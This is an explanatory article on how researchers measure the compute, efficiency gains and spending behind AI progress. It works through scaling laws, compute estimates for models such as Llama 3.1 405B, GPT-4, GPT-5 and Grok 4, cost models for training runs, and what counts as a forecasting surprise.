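# Tracking compute, algorithms and capital as drivers of AI progress, and the surprises they have produced

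## What is tracked, and what counts as a surprise

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text, computer code and mathematics have improved quickly since about 2020. Three inputs grew fast over the same period: the computation used to train them, the efficiency of the training methods, and the money that funds this work. A small research field measures these inputs to judge where AI may go next, partly because chips and dollars are easier to count than ability. It also keeps a record of forecasts. According to a popular account, AI systems kept exceeding forecasts because forecasters failed to grasp that the inputs were growing exponentially. Testing that account requires some vocabulary, one formula and a strict definition of "surprise".

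### Training a language model

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, or weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. In pre-training, the first stage, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers give the model further examples of the work they want, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify. This stage also produces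 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and use more computation each time they run.

Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a pre-training run. It depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that each token requires two operations per parameter to read and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, so C ≈ 6ND. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, therefore took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

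Researchers grade the model by its *loss*, the average error in predicting the next token. For each token of a text, they take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it and drop the minus sign, then average these scores over the text. A token scores 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

### Growth by multiplication

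A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, an online dashboard, gives 5× a year since 2020 for the training compute of frontier language models, "frontier" here meaning the most compute-intensive models of their time. Two conversions make such a figure easier to handle:

- In orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten: log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.70, so 5× a year is 0.7 OOM a year.
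- As a doubling time: 12 months × log 2 / log 5 = 12 × 0.301 / 0.699 ≈ 5.2 months.

Orders of magnitude (OOMs) are convenient because they add where factors multiply. Growth of 0.7 OOM a year, or about 5×, comes to 2.8 OOM over four years, a factor of about 625. Adding the first year's absolute rise again each year would give a factor of only 17. Errors in the rate also compound. Over five years, growth of 5× a year gives a factor of 3,125, about three times the 1,024 that 4× a year gives.

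### The scaling law

Compute matters to forecasters because a model's loss falls predictably as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was in short supply. Under a power law, each doubling of an input multiplies the loss by the same factor, which was 0.95 for parameters. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Their results also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should spend it mostly on a larger model, making the model about 5.5 times as large and training it on only 1.8 times as much data.

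Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, kept the regularity and overturned the advice. They trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the results of many training runs. Minimising L for a fixed compute budget of 6ND gives the best split between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which the adjustments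 shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made training on little data look worse than it had to and biased the comparison towards large models.

The test was Chinchilla, which used the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The formula shows where Gopher fell short. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to points recovered from a published chart and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

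| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor (E) | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Penalty for size (A/N^α) | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Penalty for data (B/D^β) | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Calculated loss (L) | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Gopher was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. The better split between size and data was a gain in efficiency because it achieved a lower loss with about the same compute. The formula also shows diminishing returns. Using five times Chinchilla's compute, with the increase split evenly between size and data, would remove about a quarter of its loss above the floor. Another factor of five would remove about a quarter of what is left.

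The formula's constants are less reliable than the shape of the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with their other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the error to fitting software that had stopped too early. Their own estimate of B, 2085, has a standard error of 1293. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about set-up and curve fitting can change the conclusions. A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for a developer who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, many developers deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

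### What an average leaves out

The loss calculated from the formula is 1.3% lower for Chinchilla than for Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, a difference the formula does not predict.

Loss is an average over all the text, so a model can gain a whole skill while its loss barely changes. Suppose the answers to sums make up one token in 100,000. A model whose loss on each of those tokens fell from 5 to 0 would have learned arithmetic, but its average loss would have dropped by only 0.00005. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day. Their clearest example is three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Every model below 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the answers right, while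 the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

Test accuracy can miss a model's progress, because an answer counts as right only once the model gives it a higher probability than the wrong ones. The probability of the right answer can rise for a long time before that happens. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports a model whose loss on a set of science questions followed the expected curve although its accuracy never rose above chance.

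Performance on a task does not always follow loss closely enough to be useful. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in 39% of cases. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), the rest are likely to be a mixture, since some tasks level off as models grow and a few get worse. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this work, highlights that the link between loss and task performance is much tighter when the training data stay the same. This helps a developer who is scaling up a single recipe much more than an outsider, who is comparing models from different companies trained on different, usually secret, data.

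### From money to effective compute

Training compute is the spending on a training run multiplied by the computing that a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49× a year. Multiplied together, these imply that compute grows 5.2× a year, close to the 5× in the compute series. The match is a little lucky, since the price-performance figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020. In orders of magnitude, higher spending adds 0.54 a year and better price-performance adds 0.17, so about three quarters of the growth came from developers spending more.

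Better methods and better data let developers get more out of the same compute. If training becomes three times as efficient in a year in which compute grows fivefold, a developer can build a model that would have needed 15 times the compute under the old methods. This combined measure is called *effective compute*, and it can't be counted directly the way chips can. Bengio and colleagues put the yearly efficiency gain at anywhere from 2× to 6×, so if compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows somewhere between 10× and 30× a year.

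Both products describe pre-training best. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used, neither of which the formula above covers.

### Who keeps the figures

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, tracks the inputs to AI progress, and its overview *Making sense of AI* lists databases of chips, training runs, investment and data centres. METR, which evaluates AI agents, tracks their ability using the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed in half its attempts. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* is the latest in a yearly series that compiles data on research, investment, adoption and policy. The Forecasting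 Research Institute collects predictions. It ran a tournament with 169 participants in 2022 and now runs a monthly panel of specialists, which *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes.

The AI Index and Epoch AI publish growth rates for computing power that can look contradictory because they measure different things. The AI Index's figure, 3.3× a year since 2022, covers the hardware behind AI models in general, while Epoch AI's figure of 5× a year covers the largest individual training runs.

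### What counts as a surprise

A result is a surprise, in the strict sense, if a forecast written and dated before the result explicitly gave it a low probability. The threshold for "low" is a convention, and 5% and 10% are both defensible.

A result counts as a surprise only if a recorded forecast gave it a low probability. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. Such a solution would therefore not count as a surprise, even if it astonished people. A very early solution might, but only if someone had also recorded a low probability for the earlier date.

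In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted the best MMLU score, and their average was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Chinchilla's 67.6%, published in March 2022, beat both. Whether that was a surprise depends on how much probability the forecasters gave to scores that high, which an average does not show. A single surprise also doesn't show that a forecaster is bad, because events with a 5% probability should happen one time in twenty. Evidence of poor forecasting is surprises that happen more often than the forecast probabilities imply, or a run of surprises in the same direction.

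People use the word for at least three other things:

- *Amazement* is a feeling, and it needs no forecast. Someone who had never thought about AI could be amazed by a system that arrived exactly on schedule.
- *A sudden jump* is a feature of the curve. GPT-3's arithmetic jumped with size, but a forecaster could in principle have expected that. Smooth progress, on the other hand, is a surprise if the forecasts had it going half as fast.
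- *An ability found after release* is a discovery about a model that already exists. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where models did far better once users prompted them to work step by step. No further training was necessary, so growth in training compute between the release and the discovery cannot be the cause.

### The claim in three premises

The popular account can now take a form that evidence could count against:

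1. The inputs grew steadily, meaning that compute, efficiency and spending each multiplied by a roughly constant factor from year to year.
2. What AI systems could do exceeded the forecasts that people had recorded.
3. The growth of the inputs explains why the forecasts fell short.

The third premise does not follow from the other two and is in some tension with the first. Steady growth is the easiest kind to extrapolate, so a forecaster who knew the trend should have done well. The explanation works only if forecasters either underestimated how fast the inputs would grow, or knew this but misjudged the progress it would produce.

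## Estimating the compute used to train a model

Checking whether compute grew steadily requires figures that developers seldom publish, so researchers usually have to estimate a model's training compute from other facts. The two standard methods are to count the arithmetic operations that training required and to calculate how many operations the chips performed in the time they ran. Both methods work for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, because Meta published the model's size, the amount of training data, the chips used and how long they ran.

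### Counting operations

1. Find the number of parameters, N.
2. Find the number of training tokens, D. Text that the model trained on twice counts twice.
3. Multiply: C ≈ 6ND.

According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, working out how to adjust the parameters takes twice as much compute as reading the token because each layer of the network needs two calculations, each requiring about as much arithmetic as the reading did. One calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights, and the other how it depends on the signals coming into the layer.

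Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same total. It may well have used the same formula, so the agreement is not an independent check.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N should be the number of parameters active for one token, because each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to 15 models, including Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. It trained on 17 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 31 times too much and more than the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

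### Multiplying chips, time and speed

1. Convert the chip-time into seconds.
2. Multiply by the chip's peak speed in the number format that the developer used.
3. Multiply by the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

Meta's model card, reproduced on Microsoft Azure's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B* page, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. An H100-hour is one hour on one Nvidia H100 chip. The total is equivalent to running 16,384 chips, the most Meta used at once, for about 78 days. It equals 1.11 × 10¹¹ H100-seconds.

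NVIDIA puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit format in which Meta measured its utilisation. Meta reached 38–43% of peak, depending on the stage. In the configuration with 16,384 chips and sequences of ordinary length, each chip managed 400 trillion operations per second, or 40.4%:

(1.11 × 10¹¹) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.404 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 17% more than the first method gave. Two known causes account for most of the gap. First, the 6ND rule leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text. By NVIDIA's count, training this model on one sequence of 8,192 tokens takes 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, 9% more than the rule gives. Second, the chip-hours probably include time when the chips did nothing useful. The run stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, and Meta reports effective training time only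 as "higher than 90%".

| | Counting operations | Chips and time |
|---|---|---|
| First answer (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Correction | Attention: +9% | Lost time: −10% |
| Corrected answer (FLOP) | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |

The remaining difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either correction. For instance, late in pre-training, Meta used about 800 billion tokens in sequences of up to 131,072 tokens, where attention takes a much larger share of the compute. The chip-hours may also include some post-training.

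For most models, the analyst has to guess the utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, puts the usual range for large runs at 30–50%. That range would have put the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is precise enough for most purposes, but the uncertainty is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details.

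A mistake about the number format can cause a larger error. The H100's peak speed doubles in an 8-bit format. For MedBERT, a medical model trained for a week on one older chip, the unreported number format and chip settings could change the compute estimate fourfold. Estimates can also differ because some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while chip makers usually count two.

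Epoch AI grades its estimates by how much guessing they involved. With 90% probability, a "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports of the model's hardware and training time. The central figure is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the factor of 31, taken literally, gives a range from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

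### Fitting a growth rate

To get a growth rate, researchers plot the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute against its publication date and fit a straight line. The slope is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, and ten raised to the slope is the factor by which compute grows each year.

The estimated growth rate can depend heavily on the start date. In Epoch AI's table of notable models, GPT-2 (February 2019) took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, GPT-3 (May 2020) took 3.1 × 10²³, and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) took 5.0 × 10²⁶. A line from GPT-2 to Grok 4 rises 5.42 OOM in 6.4 years, or 7.0× a year. A line from GPT-3 to Grok 4 rises 3.21 OOM in 5.1 years, or 4.2× a year. The first rate is higher because it includes the jump to GPT-3, which used about 160 times as much compute as GPT-2. Fitting a line through many models gives a steadier estimate, but an early jump still affects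 the slope.

The growth estimate also depends on which models are included. Epoch AI calls a model notable if, for example, it improved on the best result on a recognised test, or researchers cited it over 1,000 times. When Epoch ran this analysis, its database held more than 2,700 models, of which 428 were notable, dated from 2010 or later and had a compute estimate. From these, it estimates that training compute grew 4.7× a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 5.2×. The sample is very mixed, and its 2023 models include both GPT-4 and PeptideBERT, a small biology model that used about 400 million times less compute. Publication date accounts for only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute.

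Measuring how fast the largest runs grew requires a narrower sample. Epoch AI's series for frontier language models includes only those that were among the top five by compute when they were released. (Elsewhere it uses the top ten, so the meaning of "frontier" varies.) The series starts in 2020 and is the source of the 5× annual growth figure on Epoch AI's dashboard, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The interval for notable models lies entirely within that range, so the two figures are not evidence that training compute grew faster for frontier language models than for the rest.

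An error in one model's estimate matters less for the slope of the trend than for that model's own figure. A mistake of a factor of three moves one point by half an order of magnitude, while the top-five trend has risen by about four orders of magnitude since 2020. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the line would shift up but its slope would stay the same. Errors that change systematically over time are more serious because they distort the slope. Utilisation was about 25% for GPT-3 and around 40% for Llama 3.1 405B, so an analyst who assumed 30% for both would overstate the compute for the earlier run, understate it for the later one and get too flat a line.

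### From 11× a year to 5×

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× a year. This is the best-known early estimate of the growth rate, and it is far higher than today's.

Sevilla and colleagues revisited the question in 2022 with more models and a longer period. Their paper, Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, divides the history into three eras. Before about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with improvements in chips. After that, it doubled about every six months. From late 2015, a separate group of large-scale models appeared, mostly from companies, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same date.

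Epoch AI has kept extending the data. Its page on notable models gives a headline growth rate of 4.4× a year since 2010, although the regression table on the same page gives the 4.7× cited above.

| Estimate | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | Largest runs | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Notable models | 2010–2022 | about 4× | about 6 months |
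| Epoch AI | Notable models | since 2010 | 4.4× (or 4.7×) | 5.6 months (or 5.4) |
| Epoch AI | Top five language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

Readers may also see "44× a year" attributed to Epoch AI. This figure conflicts with Epoch AI's own page and looks like 4.4 with the decimal point missing. It can't be right, because training compute growing 44× a year from GPT-3's level would have reached 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by May 2022, more than the estimate for Grok 4 three years later.

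For the early years, Epoch AI's current table gives a growth rate close to the 2018 estimate. AlexNet, an image-recognition network built at the University of Toronto in 2012, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Google's translation system GNMT took 6.6 × 10²¹ four years later, a rise of 11× a year. Over the next three and a half years or so, from GNMT to GPT-3, the rise was only 2.9× a year.

Training compute grew quickly at first because of a one-time shift from university groups to large companies. In 2012 a university group could train a record-setting model, and within a few years large companies were using their own data centres. A trend line from 2012 to 2018 starts among what Sevilla and colleagues class as ordinary models and ends among large-scale ones, so the jump between the two groups makes it steeper.

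Cost also limited the growth of training compute. The computing power a dollar buys has lately grown by about 1.5× a year. At that pace, increasing training compute by 11.5× a year means spending nearly eight times as much each year. If the largest training run had grown by 11.5× a year from GNMT until July 2025, it would have needed about 28,000 times the compute of Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, so a run that size would cost around $14 trillion at the same price per unit of compute.

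Training compute has grown since then mainly because developers use more chips at once, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth, and faster chips also contributed.

### The largest known run

Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and was still the largest known to Epoch AI in September 2026. Its predecessor, Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

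The evidence for the figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is thin. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is "significant". By the hardware formula, 246 million H100-hours at full speed in BF16 would yield 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the figure implies a utilisation of 57%. The usual 30–50% would give 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 4.4 × 10²⁶. Perhaps xAI's chips ran unusually efficiently or used a faster number format for part of the work, or perhaps the two estimates rest on slightly different assumptions. Epoch AI gives its best-documented models an uncertainty of a factor of three either way, and the uncertainty here seems at least as large. A factor of three would give a range of 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

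The record is also old, dating from July 2025. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year since then, it would have passed 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly than that, or developers have trained bigger models without revealing enough for outsiders to estimate their compute, and the public data aren't enough to tell which.

### Models whose developers disclose too little

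Epoch AI has asked researchers to publish their compute as a matter of routine, in an opinion piece that *Please Report Your Compute* summarises. Meta's openness about Llama 3.1 remains unusual among makers of large models. Where a developer reveals neither the size and data nor the chips and hours, Epoch AI works backwards from how well the model performs:

1. Collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks (standard tests), including models whose compute is known.
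2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to training compute.
3. Take the undisclosed model's score and read off the compute at which the curve reaches it.
4. Check the method by leaving out some of the scores, then combine the result with anything known about the developer's chips.

For image and video models, which lack standard benchmarks, it uses other measures of quality such as which outputs users prefer.

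This procedure assumes that the undisclosed model turned compute into ability about as efficiently as the others. To make this assumption more reasonable for the leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or better. The estimate would still be too high for a developer with a better method, because the procedure attributes higher scores to more compute. The estimates also can't be used to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores, since they were derived from those scores, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such analyses.

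### GPT-5 and the trouble with counting the final run

This inference would be wrong for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. To continue that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025 and which Epoch AI estimates used 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

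Changes in post-training explain this. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they learned to train reasoning models, and tripling the small amount of compute used for post-training became at least as useful as tripling the much larger amount used for pre-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let developers get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI could in principle have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, post-training data and time, and competitors were already ahead of OpenAI in coding.

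Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from a hundredth of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months, and further growth would then noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it said shortages of good data or reinforcement learning tasks might prevent this.

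The 5× a year trend describes the largest training runs, which often did not produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5× a year would have multiplied it by 56. A forecaster who uses the trend to estimate the compute behind the most capable models will greatly overestimate it.

"Training compute" here also means only the final run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

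Even the compute used in the final training run is becoming harder to estimate. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task and learns from the graded results. Writing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six more. The total therefore depends on how many attempts the model made, how long they were and how many the developer threw away, and outsiders rarely know any of this. Companies may disclose only a ratio. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

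Reinforcement learning also makes the hardware method less reliable. In one analysis, Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training. The same number of chip-hours can therefore represent very different amounts of arithmetic, depending on how a developer divided them between the two.

Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model generated, complicates these estimates. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train the large model that generated its data. Meta used the 405B model in its Llama 3 family to improve the smaller ones during post-training. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, took 1.46 million H100-hours to train, and adding the 405B model's hours would make that figure 22 times as large. Counting all of those hours would be too much, since the large model had other uses, but there is no agreed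 rule for what share to count.

One way around these problems is to estimate each developer's total compute rather than the compute used for each model. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). These totals include compute used for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, but they cannot show how much went into any particular model.

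## Estimating what a training run costs

Pricing the chip-hours turns a compute estimate into a cost estimate, and the result depends heavily on which price is used. For GPT-4, four reasonable methods give figures from $40 million to $800 million because they measure different things.

| Question | What the figure counts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the final run use up? | The value that the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity | $40 million |
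| What would a customer have paid for it? | The chip-hours at a cloud company's rental price | $79 million |
| What did it cost to develop the model? | Hardware and electricity for experiments and the final run, plus research staff | about $140–190 million |
| What did someone have to buy first? | All the hardware at its full price | $800 million |

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) sets out the cost models in the first three rows, and the fourth row is a by-product of that work. The rental figure comes from Stanford's AI Index, via Visual Capitalist's *Charted*. The development figure is a rough calculation from two of the 2024 paper's results. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's hardware cost over its whole development at $90 million, and they found that hardware made up 47–64% of the total for the four models they examined in this detail.

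### The three cost models

The amortised cost of a training run includes hardware only for the part of its life that the run takes up. Chips are still useful after a run ends, but they lose value as better ones appear. Cottier and colleagues assume that this loss is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip bought for $100 is worth about $72 a year later. On average, chips made up 44% of the amortised cost of a final run, the rest of the server 29%, the network between servers 17% and electricity 9%.

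Estimating cost from rental prices is simpler than amortising the hardware, since the price per hour already covers electricity and networking. The rental estimates were about twice as high on average, partly because cloud companies charge enough to make a profit and many large developers own their hardware or have private deals. The gap is widest for Google, which designs its own chips (TPUs). The AI Index puts the cost of training Gemini 1.0 Ultra at $192 million, while the amortised estimate, which values each TPU at about $5,000, is $30 million.

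The development model requires the most guesswork. To allow for experiments and failed attempts, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2. For staff, they counted the contributors named in each paper, assumed that each typically spent about a fifth of their time on the model, and used median pay of $330,000 a year, including shares. Staff made up 29–49% of the total cost and electricity 2–6%. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, with 941 named contributors and unusually cheap chips.

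Few real bills are available to compare with these estimates. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, its 2022 imitation of GPT-3, implies that the final run cost $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For models trained on chips sold openly, Cottier and colleagues expect the true amortised cost to lie between 0.3 and 4 times their estimate. Their estimates leave out the cost of training data and the data-centre building.

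### The cost of Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's disclosure of 30.84 million H100-hours removes the largest uncertainty for this model. For the rental estimate, Epoch AI supplies a price, since it assumed $1.90 to $2.20 an hour when it estimated the cost of Grok 4. At $2:

30.84 million hours × $2 ≈ $62 million

The AI Index gives $170 million for the same run, or about $5.50 per chip-hour. The difference between the two estimates comes from the hourly price. An analyst who doesn't check the date and terms of a rental price can easily be off by a factor of three.

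Amortisation takes more steps:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one H100 | Epoch AI's price for 2023 | $30,000 |
| Add its share of the server | × 1.64, the average for earlier Nvidia chips | $49,200 |
| Add networking | × 1.23 | $60,500 |
| Value when training began | 1.21 years of depreciation at 0.14 OOM a year | $40,900 |
| Chip-years used | 30.84 million hours ÷ 8,760 | 3,520 |
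| Hardware cost | 32% of that value per chip-year | $46.5 million |
| Electricity used | 1.17 kW per chip, everything included | 36 GWh |
| Electricity cost | $0.10 per kWh | $3.6 million |
| Total | | about $50 million |

The 1.21 years run from December 2022, three months after the H100's release, to the estimated start of training in March 2024. That estimate counts back from Meta's release of the model in July 2024, allowing about 78 days for the run and, following Cottier and colleagues, 60 days between the end of training and publication. The 32% is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. It is the instantaneous annual rate at which a chip loses value, and the loss over a full year is slightly lower, at 28%.

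To estimate electricity use, Epoch AI starts with the H100's maximum draw of 0.7 kW. It multiplies this by 2.03 to account for other equipment and by 0.75 because chips seldom run at maximum power. Cooling and power distribution add another 10% in a data centre like Meta's.

The server factor is probably the weakest number in the table. Cottier and colleagues mention a cost breakdown for an H100 server that implies a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.64, which would lower the total to $43 million. As a rough check, the news item *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train* reports that Epoch AI's $490 million estimate for Grok 4 is more than nine times the estimated cost of Llama 3. That puts Llama 3 below about $54 million.

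Buying the 16,384 chips with their servers and network would have cost about $1 billion, 20 times the amortised cost. The ratio is the same for GPT-4. Amortised cost is the right figure for judging whether a model's revenue can cover the resources it used, but a newcomer without the hardware has to rent it or raise something closer to the purchase price.

### Growth, and the billion-dollar run

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a summary by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), applies the amortised method to 45 frontier models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. It finds that costs grew 2.4× a year from 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0× to 3.1×. A later version of the full paper uses 41 models and finds the same rate, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. Calculating costs from rental prices instead gives a rate of 2.5× a year. As with compute,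 the growth rate is more reliable than the estimate for any single model.

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started with GPT-4, at $40 million in March 2023, and projected growth of 2.4× a year. Over 3.8 years, that multiplies the cost by 28, to $1.1 billion.

The same line passes through about $310 million in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Grok 4 cost $490 million, well above the line. Publicly recorded costs then stalled. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the costliest run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds it roughly ten times as expensive as GPT-4, still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If costs had kept growing 2.4× a year from Grok 4, they would have passed $1 billion around May 2026.

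No published estimate confirms the forecast, though a billion-dollar run may well have happened. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and leading developers rarely disclose enough for anyone to estimate the cost of a particular run. Grok 4 itself might have cost more than $1 billion, since the estimate's error range of 0.3 to 4 times spans about $150 million to $2 billion.

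Industry statements have not been a better guide. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025).

### What a dollar of chips buys

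Costs have grown more slowly than compute because chips now provide more computing power per dollar. Epoch AI measures this price-performance by dividing the total peak speed of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. It counts an operation on 16-bit numbers as twice as much work as one on 8-bit numbers, so a chip does not look better just because its maker quotes a speed for a less precise format.

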